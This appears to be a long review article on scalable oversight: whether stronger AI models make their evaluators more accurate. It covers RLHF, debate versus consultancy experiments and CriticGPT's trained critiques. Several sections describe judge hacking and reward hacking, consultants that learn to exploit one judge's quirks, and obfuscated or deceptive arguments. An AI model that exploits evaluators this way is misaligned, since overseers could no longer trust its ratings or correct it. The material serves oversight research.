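# Whether stronger AI models make their evaluators more accurate

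## What evaluator accuracy means and why a stronger model could raise or lower it

Developers train AI language models partly on ratings. A person or another AI model judges whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that was approved. The rater is called the *evaluator*, or *judge* in many papers, and *evaluator accuracy* is how often its verdict matches the known truth. On a growing number of tasks, the model is better than its evaluator. Researchers disagree about what happens to accuracy as this *capability gap* widens. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder for evaluators to catch, but the model may also help evaluators catch them by arguing against a false answer or explaining what is wrong with it. The wider problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor is called *scalable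 oversight*.

### How a rating becomes a lesson

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples new answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), an AI model provides the feedback instead, either by labelling preferences or by scoring answers directly. RLAIF is attractive largely because it is cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, and of an AI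 one at less than a cent.

Training rewards answers that look right to the evaluator, whether or not they are right. How much harm the evaluator's errors do depends a lot on whether they are random. Random errors mostly average out over many ratings, but a bias affects the reward in the same way each time, so training reinforces whatever triggers it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, and that AI ratings are the reverse. This makes human ratings sound somewhat more reliable than they are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that raters can share the same mistake, see only part of the situation, and misgrade hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time.

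Suppose an evaluator tends to approve proofs that confidently skip a step. Training a model to win the evaluator's approval makes such proofs more common, so the evaluator's accuracy falls even though the evaluator has not changed. This is called *judge hacking*, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of giving better answers or sound arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model in training. They expect this situation to arise naturally as developers use the previous generation of a model to judge the next.

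Developers can also use ratings to steer output without training the model. In *best-of-N* sampling, a developer generates N answers and keeps the one that scores highest. In both training and sampling, the evaluator's blind spots matter more as selection for approval, called *optimisation pressure*, gets stronger.

An evaluator can make two kinds of error: approving a wrong answer (a *false acceptance*) or rejecting a right one (a *false rejection*). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. This slightly understates the harm of false rejections, since many training algorithms score an answer relative to other answers to the same question, so an unrewarded right answer can become less likely. But the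 asymmetry seems basically correct, which is a reason to check which kind of error decreased in any study.

### Why accuracy could fall, and why it could rise

A stronger model could make its evaluators less accurate. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* says that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, "its mistakes become more subtle" and its human trainers have more trouble spotting them. This can happen even if the model has no intent to deceive. Crude errors disappear first because evaluators catch them and training removes them, so the remaining errors are disproportionately the ones evaluators miss.

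The same capability could also make evaluators more accurate. Someone who could never have found a bug in a program can often confirm it after seeing an input that makes the program crash, and a stronger model can find more such inputs. This argument rests on a common assumption in the field that recognising or criticising an answer is easier than producing it.

A stronger model can make evaluation both easier and harder at the same time. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. The open question is which effect is larger, and under what conditions.

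### Critique, consultancy and debate

A *critique* is a written account of what is wrong with an answer. The model that gives the answer is the *proposer*, and the model that assesses or attacks it is the *critic*. In *self-critique*, one model plays both roles, and it may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able or disposed to explain why.

In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer to the judge, who can usually ask it questions, and nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces this set-up to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used it as a baseline for debate. It also observes that consultancy closely resembles everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) adds a simpler baseline,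 direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help.

In *debate*, two models argue against each other and a judge then gives a verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), researchers at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They describe a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the assumption that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and the hope is that training pushes both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

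Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this could help a weak judge so much. Alice claims to know how many primes there are in a huge range. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also give the count for each half of the range, and if her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice splits that half again, and so on. A range of $2^n$ numbers shrinks to a single number after $n$ halvings, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge only adds, subtracts and checks one number, yet Alice always loses if her total is false and Bob knows which half is wrong each time.

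In complexity theory, a judge who only checks a proposed answer can handle NP problems, whose solutions are quick to verify. A judge watching a perfectly played debate can handle PSPACE, the problems solvable with a modest amount of memory and any amount of time. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question, and the researchers worry that a judge may keep a false initial belief or fail to follow the argument. They also concede that training agents to be as convincing as possible sounds rather like training them to deceive.

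Later theoretical work found more conditions that debate depends on. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side in the original framework may need an exponential number of computation steps, and they design protocols in which a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially more. The 2018 proposal also treats a debater's failure to refute a claim as good evidence for the claim. That inference fails if a false argument can be so tangled that the opponent cannot locate the flaw, a problem known as *obfuscated arguments*. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a correct verdict is not enough for safety, because debaters can still choose what else their arguments convey.

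The central assumption, that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one, can be tested using models' *persuasiveness*, which is how often a judge sides with a model, whichever answer it was told to defend. If the assumption holds, extra skill should help the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer, so judges should be more accurate when debaters are more persuasive. There is no similar reason to expect better accuracy in consultancy, where nobody contradicts the model, so a more persuasive model defending a wrong answer should win more often.

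### Knowing more and thinking better

Testing these ideas properly requires a model much more capable than its judge, and few existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the model more information than the judge, as a substitute for better reasoning. In their small demonstration, the agents saw a whole handwritten digit and the judge saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. This created an *information gap*, meaning that the model has evidence the evaluator lacks. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same approach with science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Their debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it.

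A debater can close an information gap by quoting the decisive sentence, because the judge then knows what the debater knows about that point. Under a capability gap, the judge may have the whole program and problem statement and still be unable to tell whether the program works, so the critic has to show the flaw in a way the judge can check. Good results under an information gap may therefore come more from retrieval than from better checking.

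*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a recommendation from the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that the gap in experiments should ideally come from several abilities, because future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) try another kind of gap, in tools, by giving a calculator to the agent but not to the judge.

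### An invented example, and the measures it calls for

Suppose, with made-up figures, that an evaluator checks 100 answers from a model that gets 70 of them right. The evaluator accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A stronger model gets 85 out of 100 right. The evaluator still accepts 95% of the right answers, but the stronger model's mistakes are subtler, so it accepts 80% of the wrong ones.

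| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 85 |
| Right answers that the evaluator accepts | 66.5 | 80.75 |
| Wrong answers that the evaluator accepts | 18 of 30 | 12 of 15 |
| Total approvals | 84.5 | 92.75 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 83.75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The obvious measures improved. Accuracy rose by more than five points, and the excess of approvals over right answers fell from 14.5 to 7.75. About 13% of approved answers are now wrong, down from 21%, so someone who reads only approved answers is also better off.

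Yet the evaluator catches only a fifth of the wrong answers, down from two fifths. If it had judged the stronger model as well as the weaker one, accuracy would have reached 86.75%. The better answers raised accuracy by 8.25 points, and the worse evaluation lowered it by 3. An evaluator that approved every answer would score 85% on the stronger model, which is higher than the actual evaluator's score. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make the same objection to raw accuracy with an imaginary protocol named OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. This protocol scores very well when the model is mostly truthful, even though it provides no oversight.

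Training feels the loss through the difference between the two acceptance rates. If $x$ is the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts and $b$ the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

$$\text{approval rate} = a\,x + b\,(1 - x).$$

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a real improvement changes the approval rate by the size of the improvement multiplied by $a - b$, which statisticians call Youden's J. In the example, J falls from 0.35 to 0.15. If a model became right ten percentage points more often, its approval rate would rise by 3.5 points at the earlier value of J but only 1.5 points at the later one.

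*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the right answers that the evaluator accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects. It carries the same information as J on a more familiar scale, where 50% means no ability to tell right from wrong. *Macro-F1* starts from the F1 score, which combines how many answers of a class the evaluator identifies with how often it is correct when it names that class, and averages the scores for the right and the wrong answers. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the correlation between verdict and truth, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. In the notation above, and with $p$ for the approval rate, it equals

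$$(a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{x\,(1 - x)}{p\,(1 - p)}},$$

which is Youden's J, rescaled by how evenly the answers split into right and wrong and the verdicts into approvals and rejections.

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because plain accuracy would favour a judge that defaults to one verdict. In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues prefer the Matthews coefficient, which takes in all four outcomes (right and wrong answers, each accepted or rejected) and which they consider less sensitive than accuracy to an uneven mix of right and wrong answers. But both measures do depend on that mix. If the evaluator still accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, but the stronger model is right 97% of the time, macro-F1 drops from 0.69 to about 0.62 and the Matthews coefficient from 0.44 to 0.25, while balanced accuracy stays at 67.5%. This matters for any study that follows one evaluator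 as the model improves, because either score can fall without any change in the evaluator.

All these measures need a known truth, so most of the experiments use *verifiable tasks*, such as code with tests, maths with a known result, or reading questions with an agreed answer. Researchers can also fix in advance how often the consultant argues for the right answer. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, which makes plain accuracy equal to balanced accuracy. But this gives debate an easy baseline to beat, because, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out, hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Letting the consultant choose its own answer removes that handicap but brings back the rubber-stamp problem, because current models mostly choose correctly. The result of comparing debate with consultancy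 therefore depends partly on who picked the consultant's answer.

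## Debate experiments in which more persuasive models made judges more accurate

The best evidence that stronger models can make their evaluators more accurate comes from debates about a story the judge cannot see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran such debates with models that varied widely in skill and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Earlier attempts had given little reason to expect this result.

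### The first attempts

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and argue for one of two answers to a question about each. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset that most of the later debate studies also use. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts from the passage. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. Depending on the question, they saw the passage alone, the passage and excerpts, or the passage, excerpts and arguments. They were most accurate when they saw the passage and excerpts without the arguments.

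One possible reason was that the arguments included no rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added written counter-arguments and gave a smaller, selected set of judges up to five minutes per judgement. Accuracy did not improve. When the scoring rule only mildly encouraged abstaining, judges were right 74.8% of the time when given the passage and excerpts, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. The small decline was not statistically significant.

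In both studies the judges could look at the passage themselves, so they could answer without trusting anyone. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge did not have access to the story but could question the debaters and decide when to stop. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired about half of New York University's debate team. Judges reached 84% accuracy when these people debated and 74% when one of them acted as a consultant. Debate showed no such benefit when AI models took the same roles, with accuracy of 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. For the same amount of text, the AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Debate seemed to help when the debaters were skilled at it, which AI models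 in 2023 were not yet.

### The hidden-story experiment

Khan and colleagues mainly used GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which developers have long since replaced. They kept only QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories. Most of the stories were from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the judges were unlikely to know them. Every reader with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly, but fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds had. The judge chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting.

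Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument at the same time, having seen the earlier rounds. They were instructed to open with their case, then attack the opponent's argument, then answer the opponent's attack. Apart from the assigned answer, the two sides had nearly identical instructions, and neither was told which answer was right. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so both kinds of transcript had at most 900 words. The limits were necessary because the model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse.

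Model judges also favoured answers based on their position on the page, so the researchers had them judge every transcript twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. A later paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reports that when open-source judges started with good grounds for their answers, debate made them more accurate in one order and less accurate when the order was reversed.

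A program checked each of the debaters' quotations against the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified if the words matched. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

To get debaters of different strengths, the researchers combined several models with two methods of improving arguments without training. In the more effective method, best-of-N sampling, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument. Another model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, read each version alongside a stock reply from the opponent but, like the judge, could not see the story. The debater then used the version most likely to persuade this model. In the other method, critique-and-refinement, a critic that had read the story proposed improvements, a model picked the most helpful proposal, and the debater rewrote its argument. Neither method used the correct answers, so both selected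 only for persuasiveness.

The table gives judges' accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo as debater or consultant, using the best of 16 versions. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

When GPT-4-Turbo could read the whole story, it scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the distance between guessing and reading.

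The human results come from 21 people who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The 60% baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The researchers chose the 21 judges from 30 recruits by how well they agreed with one another and how clearly they explained their decisions, because selecting by accuracy would have required using the correct answers. In some debates the judges could question the debaters, but surprisingly this made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

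The judges' confidence also tracked their accuracy. In debates without questions from the judge, 65% of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. A developer who used debate to produce training data could therefore discard the low-confidence ratings.

The judges' mistakes are perhaps the most encouraging part of the study. The researchers read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong parts of the story, often when a decisive sentence was available. A stronger model should choose better quotes as a debater, but there is no reason to expect it to reveal more evidence as a consultant defending the wrong answer.

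### Why persuasiveness can raise accuracy

To test whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling or refinement. Each debater faced four opponents on 291 questions and argued both sides of every question. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the researchers measured how often the judge was right.

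Debaters with higher ratings produced more accurate verdicts with three different model judges. But judges became less accurate the more often consultants persuaded them.

The ratings show how both can be true. Under the Elo system, a debater with rating $E_1$ beats one with rating $E_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}.$$

Each debater in the study has two further ratings, $E^C$ for its debates on the correct side and $E^I$ for those on the incorrect side. When a model debates its copy, one of them has the right answer, and the judge is accurate exactly when that one wins. If $A = E^C - E^I$ is the rating advantage of defending the right answer, then

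$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-A/400}}.$$

An advantage of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 100 gives 64%, and 200 gives 76%, which is about what GPT-4-Turbo's debates reached. Reaching 90% would take an advantage of roughly 380.

This formula does not include the debater's overall rating. If better sampling adds 150 points to a debater's rating on both sides, the new version beats the old one about 70% of the time, but $A$ does not change and the judge is no more accurate. If the same effort adds 150 points on the right side and only 50 on the wrong side, an advantage of 100 becomes 200, and accuracy rises from 64% to 76%. If the two gains are reversed, accuracy falls from 64% to 50%.

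Greater persuasiveness therefore makes judges more accurate only if $A$ grows with it, which does not follow from the mathematics. In the tournament $A$ did grow, since debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. The test on separate questions confirmed that their judges were more accurate. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this pattern.

Consultancy has no opponent to cancel out a general talent for sounding convincing. If half of the consultants defend the right answer, and $a$ and $b$ are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

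$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

A consultant who always persuades the judge leaves the judge's accuracy at 50%, so accuracy must eventually fall toward that level as consultants become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues included this endpoint in the data when they fitted their trend line. They think accuracy declines before that point because ordinary training already makes models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so extra optimisation has more room to improve the defence of wrong answers. In a debate between copies of the same model, by contrast, one side always loses, however persuasive both become.

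### How firm the trends are

Accuracy does trend upward in debate, but the paper calls this a "strong correlation" without giving a coefficient. The correlations of about 0.99 in its appendix are between Elo and TrueSkill, another rating system, and don't involve accuracy.

Much of the range in persuasiveness came from the choice of model. GPT-3.5-Turbo took the bottom five places in the combined ranking, so the trend is partly a contrast between one weak model and several better ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the trend's direction as ambiguous among debaters at the level of GPT-4. The link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy also weakened when a model unlike the judge selected the arguments.

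The comparison is only rough for human judges. Khan and colleagues showed them debates by two weaker debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 and the other on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Consistent with the trend, the judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, even though the debaters' ratings differed by 139 points. Those ratings came from model judges, and people may find different things persuasive. Each experiment also used different questions, so the human evidence supports little more than the direction of the trend.

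The downward trend for consultants has a different weakness, which is that the model judge was too trusting. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. By the formula above, a judge that agrees so often can be at most 60% accurate, even if all its rejections are correct. The 54% score in consultancy therefore reflects GPT-4-Turbo's tendency to agree as much as the dangers of persuasion.

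In 2026 Elasky and colleagues found that their prompt had made a smaller judge model too suspicious. The model overruled single speakers who were right, which again exaggerated the advantage of hearing two sides. Human judges were less gullible than GPT-4-Turbo, so the ten-point difference between their accuracy in debate and in consultancy is a fairer estimate of what debate added.

### How much depended on quotations

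Khan and colleagues also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo could only argue, without the quotation system, or could only quote. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, which made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to lie. The researchers kept the arguments because they make a debate easier for people to read and are closer to how people use language models.

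This agrees with Parrish and colleagues, whose workers benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. It also suggests that the stronger debaters were better at quoting. They used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. In Khan and colleagues' survey of the human judges, 81% of respondents said they relied mostly on quotations.

The exchange between the debaters seems to have mattered much less. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate with more rounds. The debaters attacked each other's arguments and defended their own in the second and third rounds, so those rounds should have made judges more accurate if refutation were the main benefit.

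The judges' reliance on verified quotations limits how far this result applies. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a way to verify quotations, a debater could invent an alternative story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out. They expect useful debate to rest on evidence that someone can check, such as trusted sources, simulations or experimental data. They also state that their experiment tested a gap in information rather than capability. In their preliminary trials without a text hidden from the judge, debate did not improve accuracy.

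Most of the positive evidence comes from this one kind of task. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) again uses QuALITY, with a judge who sees only the debate, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extends the comparison to claims about COVID-19 and the climate. Its model judges, GPT-4o and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B, gained accuracy when a consultant was right and lost a lot when the consultant was wrong. With debate, their accuracy improved less but was steadier.

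### Training models to win

Best-of-N sampling only selects among arguments that a model can already write. Training can optimize for persuasiveness much more strongly, and two studies trained debaters this way on QuALITY passages that the judge couldn't see.

The first experiment was at Anthropic, and Ansh Radhakrishnan described it in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the argument that the judge preferred and penalised the other, in proportion to the strength of the preference. This training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive still.

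The judge was also trained, on questions with known answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without seeing the arguments stayed at about 67%. This rise compares earlier and later judges across the whole set of debaters, so it does not show that better debaters help. When Radhakrishnan compared judge accuracy with debaters' ratings, he found no strong effect of rating on accuracy. He thought the models' limited ability was a more likely cause than a flaw in debate. He also found that accuracy was much worse when one debater was much stronger than the other, which is a reason to have a model debate a copy of itself.

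Arnesen and colleagues found what had been missing, evidence that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. They first had to correct their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which was too trusting. It sided with their consultants 72% of the time before any consultancy training, so they trained it further on human verdicts until its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. Their debater, the much smaller Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, began by learning to imitate transcripts of earlier debates.

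The researchers then had the model debate itself and write two versions of each speech for one side. They continued the debate from each version to the end and scored that version by the judge's final confidence in that side, whether or not the side was correct. They trained the debater to favour the higher-scoring speech with a variant of *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred output in a pair more likely.

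By the end of this training, the debater beat the version that had only imitated transcripts 82.5% of the time, and judges of its debates were four percentage points more accurate. The judge sided with consultants trained in the same way about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy showed no clear change. With a well-calibrated judge, the downward trend for consultants disappeared, but the upward trend for debaters remained.

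The four-point gain in accuracy is small compared with how much more persuasive the debater became. On the Elo scale, winning 82.5% of the time corresponds to a lead of about 270 points. Near the 77% accuracy that debate averaged in this study, a gain of four percentage points requires only about 40 more points of $A$. The comparison is loose, because Arnesen and colleagues decided each win over a pair of debates with the sides swapped, which stretches the scale. Even so, most of what the debater learned probably helped it about equally on either side, and only the small remainder helped the judge.

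Arnesen and colleagues also tested two stronger versions of consultancy alongside the ordinary one, to separate the possible sources of debate's advantage. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In *double consultancy*, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant sees the other's case. Accuracy, averaged over the stages of training, was as follows:

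| | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate came from letting the judge hear and compare a case for each answer. Replies to the opponent can account for at most the other two points, and probably less, because one-round debates, which allow no replies, produced equally accurate verdicts. The researchers conclude that explicit refutation does not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. This fits poorly with the original theory of debate, which relies on refutation.

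Having an opponent may matter more during training than during evaluation. After training, the debater's speeches contained nearly twice as many quoted words as before. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, though this result was barely significant. Almost everything the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The consultants' new skills were also specific to the judge used in their training. When a second judge, GPT-4o, assessed models from different stages of training, the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned to exploit quirks of one judge, while debaters had learned something that convinces judges more generally. A judge may be less likely to accept an unsupported claim when it also sees a better-supported one.

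### Whether the advantage comes from truth or from honesty

The other limit that Khan and colleagues acknowledge is that developers had trained the debaters to be honest, and the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Every concession makes the judge look more accurate. $A$ could therefore be large because the truth is easier to defend, or because honesty training makes the model argue less well for wrong answers. Only the first would protect a judge from a deceptive model. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing tempting wrong answers and by refining their prompts for persuasiveness instead of accuracy, but they leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

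Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, directly tested whether a model's beliefs affect how persuasive it is. They collected 300 questions without a right answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and counted an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when the wording changed. Each of the four models was consistent on 145 of the questions. The models debated one another on both sides of these, with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, and all four had higher ratings when they defended what they believed. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' beliefs, it more often preferred arguments against those beliefs, finding them clearer and more relevant.

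The models may therefore have won with worse arguments, perhaps because the judge already agreed with them. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was debating, and Carro and colleagues infer that its own opinions played a substantial part. If the judge and the debaters tend to share opinions, a debater that defends its own belief is usually defending the judge's too. The study cannot measure accuracy because its questions have no right answers, so it gives only weak support to the idea that lying is harder.

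Arnesen and colleagues provide better evidence. Before training their debater to win, they asked it which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the wrong one on about a third of the questions. On those questions, judges of its debates still chose the right answer 65.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% in single consultancy, and they became more accurate as the debater improved. The preference is only a rough sign of what the model believed, but reluctance to lie can hardly explain this result, because the model had to argue for the right answer against its own preference. Something in the stories favoured the right answer, most likely better supporting quotations.

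Judges' accuracy rose even though training rewarded the debater as much for winning with wrong answers as with right ones, which should weaken any inclination to honesty. But the model was small and had only two rounds of fairly gentle optimisation, much less pressure than the reinforcement learning experiments of 2026 applied.

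## Model-written critiques that helped people find bugs in code

Someone who reviews a program can usually see all of it, unlike the judges in the story debates, but may still miss a bug. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could help such reviewers. At OpenAI, they trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, on answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline, most of them short Python programs. They trained their critics with RLHF, which the project's 2022 predecessor, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did not use.

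### Planting bugs to train a critic

Training a critic on ratings still has the original problem, because people have to tell good critiques from bad ones. A confident comment about an obscure library may be false, and a rater who hasn't noticed a bug can't mark down a critique for missing it.

OpenAI's solution was to have contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

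The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug, and rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions. These included whether the critique mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or nonexistent bugs, and how good it was overall. The rest of the training was standard RLHF, with a reward model trained on the overall rankings.

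The planted bugs seem to have been essential. Contractors agreed more often on which critique was better when they had a known bug to refer to, and critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

CriticGPT also searches for a good critique each time it reviews a program. It writes a series of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the program. The search forces the model to start a new quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model prefers, and goes through this four times. From the 28 critiques this produces, it picks the one with the highest value of

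$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each passage. A larger bonus gives longer critiques, which cover more problems but contain more false claims.

### What the critic found

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of test programs, one with planted bugs and one with ChatGPT's own errors that an earlier rater had caught. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also wrote critiques. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per program.

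On the planted bugs, both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model asked for a critique caught many more than the contractors did. Other contractors, who did not know who wrote each critique, preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On the naturally occurring errors, they preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of cases. The researchers think the contractors missed so many bugs mainly because their reviews were short, and secondarily because they lacked some knowledge and the bugs were difficult. They expect some people could have outperformed the models. But these contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, so they are the relevant comparison for training.

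Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, whether or not they had been trained as critics. Extrapolating from this trend, McAleese and colleagues estimate that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the trained critic, even when the critic doesn't use the search. They call the extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, which resemble the critic's training data. On naturally occurring errors, the critic without the search could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

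The researchers also ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% were rated similarly low.

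The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made raters four times better at finding errors. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all answers, no more than a plain second rating found. Some contractors may also have marked an answer down because a mistaken critique persuaded them. A cleaner test would show the same flagged answers to some raters with the critique and to others without it. The result does suggest that a critic can direct a second rater's time to the answers most worth checking.

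### Invented bugs and what a person adds

In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT found a real bug but also raised an irrelevant objection. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass. A reader can confirm this in seconds by thinking of "/safedir2". CriticGPT then objected that the program might fail users who wanted to write to files because it opened them only for reading, although the task didn't require write access.

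Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs, and those that caught more also tended to invent more. This is a trade-off between *precision*, the share of reported problems that are real, and *recall*, the share of real problems that the critic reports. Changing the bonus $\lambda$ shifts CriticGPT's balance between the two. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best ratings. Missed bugs can lead people to accept faulty code, and invented bugs can lead them to reject correct code. Every program in the two test sets contained a known bug, so the tests could not show how often invented bugs lead people to reject correct code.

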